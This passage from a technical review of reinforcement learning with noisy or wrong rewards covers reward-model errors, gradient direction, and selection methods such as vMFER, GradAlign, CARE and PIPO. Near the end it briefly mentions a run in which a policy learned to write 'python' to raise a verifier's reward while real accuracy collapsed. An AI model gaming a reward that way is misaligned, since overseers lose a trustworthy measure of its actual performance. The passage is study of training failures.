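| Gradient | (0.036, 0.101, −0.138) | (0.048, −0.023, −0.025) |
| Immediate gain in true reward | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Immediate growth of the best response | 0.0029 | 0.0034 |

The two gradients are 74 degrees apart, and the error cuts the immediate gain in true reward by about 90%. But the best response grows faster. Following both gradients in very small steps gives these true rewards:

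| Training time | Trained on the true rewards | Trained with the middle reward set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The true gradient mostly moves probability from the worst response to the middle one, since both are common. By time 20 the middle response has a share of 84% and the best one has 8%. When the middle response has a share of 90% and the other two have 5% each, the true gradient and the gradient computed with a middle reward of 0 raise the true reward equally fast, but the best response's share grows over three times as fast under the second.

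Following a gradient that points partly against the true gradient can eventually produce a higher true reward than following the true gradient. If the starting shares are instead 0.01, 0.6 and 0.39, the gradient with the middle reward set to 0 is 94 degrees from the true gradient. Following it first lowers the true reward slightly, from 0.310 to about 0.306, but raises it above 0.9 by time 100. Training on the true rewards for the same time reduces the best response's share from 1% to about 0.3%.

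The steepest direction is therefore not always the best path. The step inequality from earlier still holds, but it applies only to a single step and can't determine where a sequence of steps leads when J is not concave. The error helps here only because the best response still gets the highest reward. In the earlier example where J and Ĵ peaked at different points, training on the learned objective led to the wrong point no matter how long it continued.

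### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 of Shang and colleagues compares the same two ways of training but allows many bad responses. It shows that training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer if the best response starts out rare enough. If p is the best response's initial probability, the time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the true reward, but at most as fast as 1/p when the mediocre response gets the lowest reward. The ratio of these two bounds grows slowly, increasing only about threefold when p falls by a factor of a million.

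The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also assumes orthonormal features, so changing the parameters for one response does not directly affect another's score. The conditions on the initial policy are strict. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best response must start with a probability below about 8 in a million, and the bad responses must start with a total probability between 2.5% and 5%. The worked example shows that the effect can also occur far outside these conditions.

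In a neural network, responses share parameters, so rewarding the mediocre response can also change the probability of the best one. If the best response becomes more likely, the reward may help, and it can even be necessary for reaching that response. If the best response becomes less likely, the policy takes even longer to reach it.

The benefit also has a different cause from the problem of low reward variance that Razin and colleagues describe. In the worked example, the true rewards have the higher variance at the start, 0.087 against 0.048. Their variance drops later, when the policy concentrates on the mediocre response.

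Sampling adds a practical problem. When only a rare response earns a reward, most small batches contain no reward. Shang and colleagues saw the same delay around mediocre responses when they used sampled gradients, but a team with a limited training budget may still prefer to reach a reward of 0.5 quickly than to wait much longer for a reward of 1.

### Judging a reward model by the harm its errors do

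Reward-model benchmarks usually measure ranking accuracy, which counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues proposed a harm-aware version that counts a wrong ranking as correct if the worse response scores below the average learned reward of the current policy's responses, because such a response is unlikely to gain probability. In the worked example, the reward model with scores of 1, 0 and 0 fails to rank the middle response above the worst one, so its ordinary accuracy is two out of three. The worst response's score of 0 is below the policy's average learned reward of 0.05, so the reward model's harm-aware accuracy is three out of three.

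They tested both measures by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, using another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually came closer to the best possible increase than picking the one with the highest ordinary accuracy.

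The predictions were still weak. The rank correlation between accuracy and the increase in true reward stayed below 0.4 for every version of the measure, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to probable responses did not consistently improve the predictions, and measuring accuracy on a public benchmark instead of the training prompts made them much worse. An engineer can use harm-aware accuracy to narrow a list of reward models, but a short training run with a trusted evaluation is a safer way to choose between them.

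The theory also applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

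With partial credit, the policy sometimes learned to follow both instructions quickly, even when one was much easier. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed, especially when the initial policy almost never followed both instructions. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to the all-or-nothing reward gave better results in that situation.

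## Choosing training data by gradient direction

An inaccurate signal is usually more wrong in some places than in others. A critic may be accurate only in some states, and an answer key may be wrong for a minority of problems. An engineer who cannot repair the signal can still choose which samples the policy learns from. Several methods do this by comparing gradient directions or by checking the result of the last update. The trusted information they need ranges from none to a steady supply of correct answers.

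### Agreement among critics

vMFER, the method of Zhu and colleagues, needs no trusted information. It extends robot-control methods such as TD3 and SAC, which train two or more critics at once. Each critic Qᵢ(s, a) predicts the future reward after action a in state s, and training moves the policy's actions in the direction that raises Q. Both methods keep past transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) in a large store and normally draw from it uniformly. vMFER favours transitions on which the critics agree about direction:

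1. Train the critics as usual, on uniformly drawn transitions.
2. Draw a batch for the policy update, picking each transition with probability proportional to its weight. Every transition starts with a weight of 1.
3. For each transition in the batch, let the current policy choose an action, and compute the gradient of the policy's loss with respect to that action under each critic.
4. Divide each gradient by its length, which leaves a unit vector xᵢ, and average these vectors to get x̄.
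5. Set the transition's new weight to exp(x̄ · xₑ), where xₑ belongs to the critic that the policy update uses. This is the first critic in TD3 and the one with the lowest prediction in SAC.
6. Update the policy on the batch.

If the unit vectors from two critics are at an angle α, their average x̄ has length cos(α/2) and makes an angle of α/2 with each of them, so the weight is exp(cos²(α/2)).

| Angle between the critics | Weight | Share of the top weight |
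|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.72 | 100% |
| 60° | 2.12 | 78% |
| 90° | 1.65 | 61% |
| 120° | 1.28 | 47% |
| 180° | 1.00 | 37% |

The preference is mild, since vMFER still draws a transition with fully opposed critics more than a third as often as one with perfect agreement. A new transition starts with the same low weight and keeps it until it is first drawn.

The method is named after the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution over directions whose parameter k measures how tightly they cluster. With six action dimensions, the usual estimate of k is about 25 when x̄ has length 0.9 and about 250 when it has length 0.99. Weights based on k would let a few transitions dominate, so Zhu and colleagues chose the length of x̄ instead, which gives milder weights.

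vMFER does not correct the direction that any single transition contributes, since the update still follows one critic. It changes how much each transition counts. As with GRPO's division, unequal factors can turn the gradient of the whole batch, although with two critics the factors differ by at most 2.72.

In simulated robot tasks, with five trials per result, vMFER raised average performance by 13.8% over SAC and 17.8% over TD3. It added 7.2% to the performance of a version of SAC that already favours transitions with large critic errors. On a four-legged robot, it did about as well with one critic update per step as ordinary training did with three. The extra computation is small because an action has far fewer dimensions than a policy has parameters. An average SAC update took 21.5 milliseconds with vMFER and 20.8 without it.

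Zhu and colleagues leave a measure that combines gradient direction and length to future work. Their gains therefore show that agreement in direction is useful, but not that it matters more than agreement in length.

One small test also suggests that agreement is a weak sign of a correct direction. In the test, the policy fires a single shot and earns more reward the closer the shot lands to a target. Zhu and colleagues compared uniform sampling with two selection rules. The first used only transitions on which the critics nearly agreed. The second used only transitions that moved the policy towards the best action, so it requires knowing that action. Both rules beat uniform sampling. But the transitions selected by the second rule had a fairly even spread of angles between the critics, much as under uniform sampling. If agreement reliably indicated a correct direction, those angles should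 have been mostly small.

The critics in these methods are likely to share errors, because TD3 and SAC train them all towards the same target, which includes the lower of two critics' predictions for the next state. An error in that target enters every critic, and vMFER gives full weight to a transition on which all the critics are wrong in the same way.

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) treats aligned gradients as a defect. It trains policies from a fixed dataset and uses disagreement among critics to discourage actions that the data does not cover. When the critics' gradients align, their predictions change together as an action moves away from the data, so they disagree too little to discourage it. Fixing this takes either a large number of critics or a training term that pushes their gradients apart, and the paper uses the training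 term.

### Agreement with a trusted validation set

GradAlign, the method of Yang and colleagues, compares gradients with those of a small set of problems whose answers the engineer trusts. It repeats four steps during language-model training:

1. The policy writes responses to each validation problem. The average of the problems' GRPO gradients becomes the reference direction.
2. The policy writes responses to each candidate training problem, which gives one gradient per candidate.
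3. GradAlign ranks the candidates by their cosine with the reference and keeps the top quarter, or the top twentieth in one experiment.
4. The policy trains on the selected problems for ten steps. The procedure then starts again, because the gradients have changed.

The validation gradient is a substitute for the reference gradients that Wei and colleagues computed from millions of trajectories. It takes less compute to estimate and is much noisier, but it only needs to be accurate enough to rank problems.

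In the main test, Yang and colleagues assigned rewards by coin toss for half of the problems in a mathematics collection. A verifier that rewards at random has a Youden's index of 0, so the expected gradient is zero and any sampled gradient is pure noise. With billions of parameters, noise is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so its cosine with the validation gradient should be close to zero. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 100 steps with each selection rule.

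| Selection rule | Average test accuracy | Coin-toss problems selected at the start | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.4% | 17.8% | 29.9% |
| Similarity to other training gradients | 39.1% | 33.5% | 47.5% |
| Random | 37.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Pass rate closest to 50% | 15.2% | 81.8% | 87.1% |

The common rule of picking problems with pass rates near 50% performed very poorly because rewards assigned by coin toss also produce pass rates near 50%. GradAlign's advantage shrank during training, probably because problems the policy has learned to solve give weaker gradients, which are harder to tell from noise.

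Coin tosses are a fairly easy case because their gradients have no consistent direction. GradAlign should also reject a problem with a wrong answer key if its gradient conflicts with the validation gradient, but this test does not measure how well it does so.

Yang and colleagues also compared the cosine with the inner product, which takes length into account. The cosine gave higher accuracy and separated clean problems from coin-toss problems more clearly. The inner product of two exact gradients predicts the gain from a short step, but noise can make a gradient longer and so inflate its inner product. Suppose the validation gradient has length 1. A clean problem whose gradient has length 1 and cosine 0.10 scores 0.10 on both measures. A coin-toss problem whose gradient has length 3 and, by chance, a cosine of 0.05 has an inner product of 0.15, so the inner product ranks it above the clean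 problem even though its cosine is lower.

The comparison supports ignoring gradient length when ranking problems with noisy rewards. It provides little evidence about whether an update with the wrong direction does more harm than one with the wrong length, since both rules only decide which problems to train on.

GradAlign helped most when few of the available problems suited the task. When only 12% of the problems were Countdown, a number puzzle, accuracy on Countdown reached 34.0% with GradAlign and 10.4% with random selection. With just ten validation problems, GradAlign still reached 32.7%. On a large collection of web problems, many of them valid but too easy, its average gain over random selection was only 2.1 percentage points.

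Scoring the candidates added about 65% to the training compute, assuming 16 responses per problem. The coin-toss test used 64 responses per problem for estimation. If it used 64 for the candidates as well as the validation problems, scoring took more than twice as much compute as the training updates. The earlier measurements showed that cosines are unreliable even with 32 responses, so using fewer responses to save compute would make the ranking of problems less accurate.

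The validation set also has to represent the intended task. Yang and colleagues warn that a general-knowledge validation set would select the wrong problems for a model that will be tested on competition mathematics. The rewards for the validation problems must be accurate too. In these experiments, the same language model judged both the validation and the training responses, so GradAlign could have missed errors that the judge made consistently.

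Ranking by cosine can also undervalue problems whose benefits come later. Wei and colleagues point out that the cosine does not fairly measure updates that deliberately depart from the true gradient, for instance to explore. Shang and colleagues, for example, found rewards that reduced the immediate gain but led to a better policy.

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) applies the idea to individual responses. It gives a bonus to responses whose gradients resemble the gradient of an expert solution to the same problem. Many mathematics datasets already include such solutions. Only responses that the verifier accepts can earn the bonus, so the method can favour better reasoning among accepted answers but cannot reward a correct answer that the verifier rejects.

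### Buying labels where they change the gradient most

When training problems have no answer key, one workaround is to let the policy write several responses and treat the most common answer as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that training on such votes helped at first and then collapsed. Wrong votes reinforced wrong answers, which made later votes less accurate. When they removed the prompts with wrong votes, training remained stable.

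They then asked which prompts deserve a correct label if an engineer can afford only a few. Their measure is the distance between two lists of GRPO advantages for the same responses,

d = |A − Ã|,

where A uses the correct answer and Ã uses the vote. GRPO's division gives both lists the same length, √G for a group of G responses, unless all the rewards in a group are equal. The distance therefore depends only on the angle between them.

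In one example from the paper, two of the eight responses to a problem gave the answer 3, two gave 4, one gave 6, one gave 10, and two gave no answer. The vote selected 3, but the correct answer was 6.

| | The two responses with 3 | The response with 6 | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from the vote | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Correct advantage | −0.38 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

The distance is 4.41, out of a maximum of 5.66, and the cosine between the two lists is 1 − d²/(2G) = −0.22. If the responses' scores ∇log π have equal lengths and are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the two policy gradients is also −0.22, so the vote's gradient is 103 degrees from the correct one.

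Suppose more generally that m responses give the winning but wrong answer and k responses are correct. The cosine between the lists is then

−√(mk / ((G − m)(G − k))),

which is negative whenever k is at least 1. In this simple case, a wrong vote always gives an opposed gradient if any response is correct. The cosine reaches −1 when every response gives either the winning answer or the correct one. If no response is correct, the correct advantages are all zero, so buying the label only removes a harmful update.

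Real responses share many of their words, so their scores are neither perpendicular nor equally long. The paper's theorem allows for this with a number κ, which is 1 in the simple case and grows as the scores become more uneven. The distance then gives only an upper bound on the cosine, and this bound loosens quickly as κ grows. In the example, κ = 10 raises the bound from −0.22 to 0.73. A large distance still makes a bad direction more likely, but it no longer guarantees a negative cosine.

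An engineer cannot compute d before buying the label, so the method, called CARE, predicts it. CARE trains two small classifiers on the labels bought so far, using features such as the spread of answers, the lengths of the responses and the language model's internal activations. One classifier estimates how likely the vote is to be right. CARE trains the language model on the votes with the highest estimates, between 10% and 25% of prompts in the mathematics runs, and gives less weight to those with lower estimates. For the remaining prompts, the other classifier predicts how many of the losing responses are correct, which determines d. CARE buys labels for the prompts with the largest predicted d, up to 20% of all prompts, and drops the rest.

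The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct labels at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% correct labels by true distance, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

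Buying labels for randomly chosen prompts achieved almost nothing, because the remaining wrong votes still damaged training. CARE outperformed selection by the true distance, although CARE can only estimate that distance, so much of its advantage must come from dropping doubtful prompts. The predicted distance also helped, since replacing it with random choices among the doubtful prompts lowered accuracy.

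The difference was larger on logic puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 9% of them after training on votes, 91% after training with CARE and 93% after training with all the correct labels. Training with CARE took about 8% longer than training with random labelling. CARE requires correct labels and answers that a program can compare. The tests covered only mathematics and logic, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

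### Checking whether the last update helped

An engineer can also judge an update by its result. If the true reward falls after a small step, that suggests the step went against the true gradient. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIPO, a method based on this idea that can extend GRPO, PPO and similar algorithms.

After each update, the new policy writes responses to a new batch of prompts. PIPO compares their average reward μ with the averages of the previous eight batches:

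ξ = (μ − mean of the previous averages) / (standard deviation of the previous averages).

PIPO then makes an extra update on the previous batch, with that batch's advantages multiplied by ξ if ξ is positive and by 0.1ξ if it is negative. Suppose the earlier averages have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A new average of 0.53 gives ξ = 1.5, so PIPO pushes further in the previous direction. If the new average is 0.47, ξ is −1.5, and PIPO multiplies the advantages by −0.15, which partly reverses the previous update. PIPO then makes the ordinary update on the new batch.

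The paper proves that the extra update approximately agrees with the gradient of J, and that the error shrinks as successive policies get closer together. The proof assumes that ξ is positive exactly when the last update improved J. This assumption is hard to satisfy in practice, though Wang and colleagues call it mild.

The GRPO runs made three passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems in batches of 128, or about 176 batches in total. If training raises the average reward by 0.3 overall, the average gain is 0.0017 per batch. But if the problems' pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.35, the random choice of problems shifts a batch's average reward by about 0.03, roughly 18 times the gain from training. The sign of a single comparison therefore mostly depends on whether the new problems were easy.

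The eight-batch average causes another error when reward rises quickly. If reward has been rising by 0.01 per batch, the average of the last eight batches is 0.035 below the latest batch's reward. An update that then lowers reward by 0.02 still gives a positive ξ, so PIPO reinforces that update.

PIPO nevertheless raised GRPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, from 43.9% to 46.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.0% to 48.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model. It also raised GRPO's averages by 1.1 percentage points on programming tasks and 1.8 points on tool-use tasks. These gains are small given the size of the tests. One mathematics benchmark has only 40 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the five-benchmark average by 0.5 points.

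Some of the gain may come from using each batch twice. Because PIPO multiplies negative feedback by only 0.1, random feedback with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 would repeat the previous update at a little over a third of its strength on average. When Wang and colleagues gave negative feedback its full strength, so that random effects would roughly cancel, the smaller model averaged 44.5%, only 0.6 points above ordinary GRPO. But removing negative feedback gave 44.7%, so extra repetition alone does not explain the best result. Repeating each batch's update at a fixed strength would be a useful control.

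PIPO also measures improvement with the same verifier that supplies the training reward. In the arithmetic runs where the policy learned to write "python", the verifier's reward would have risen as accuracy collapsed, and PIPO would have reinforced the updates that caused the collapse. It can detect this kind of error only if a more trustworthy verifier scores the new batch.

### Choosing among the methods

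| Method | What it needs | Error it can reduce | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| vMFER | Several critics | Errors that differ between critics | Errors that all the critics share |
| GradAlign | A small, representative validation set | Random rewards and unsuitable problems | Errors shared with the validation rewards |
| CARE | Correct answers for some prompts | Wrong votes | Wrong votes that its classifier trusts |
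| PIPO | Average rewards from successive batches | Updates that clearly lower the measured reward | Errors in the measured reward |

For robot control with several critics already in place, vMFER is worth trying because it adds little overhead. For language models, the choice between GradAlign and CARE depends on what is wrong with the data. GradAlign suits a large collection in which many problems are useful but an unknown share are not, provided the engineer has a few dozen reliable problems from the intended task. It can only select among the existing rewards, so it helps little if nearly all of them have the same error. CARE replaces some of the rewards with correct ones, so it is the better choice when the only labels come from the policy's own votes and an expert can supply more.

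The random-labelling results suggest dropping doubtful prompts before collecting many new labels. PIPO can run alongside GradAlign or CARE, but an engineer should first test it against repeating each batch, and use larger batches or a fixed set of prompts for the comparison. Scoring the fixed prompts with a trusted verifier would also let PIPO respond to errors in the training reward.
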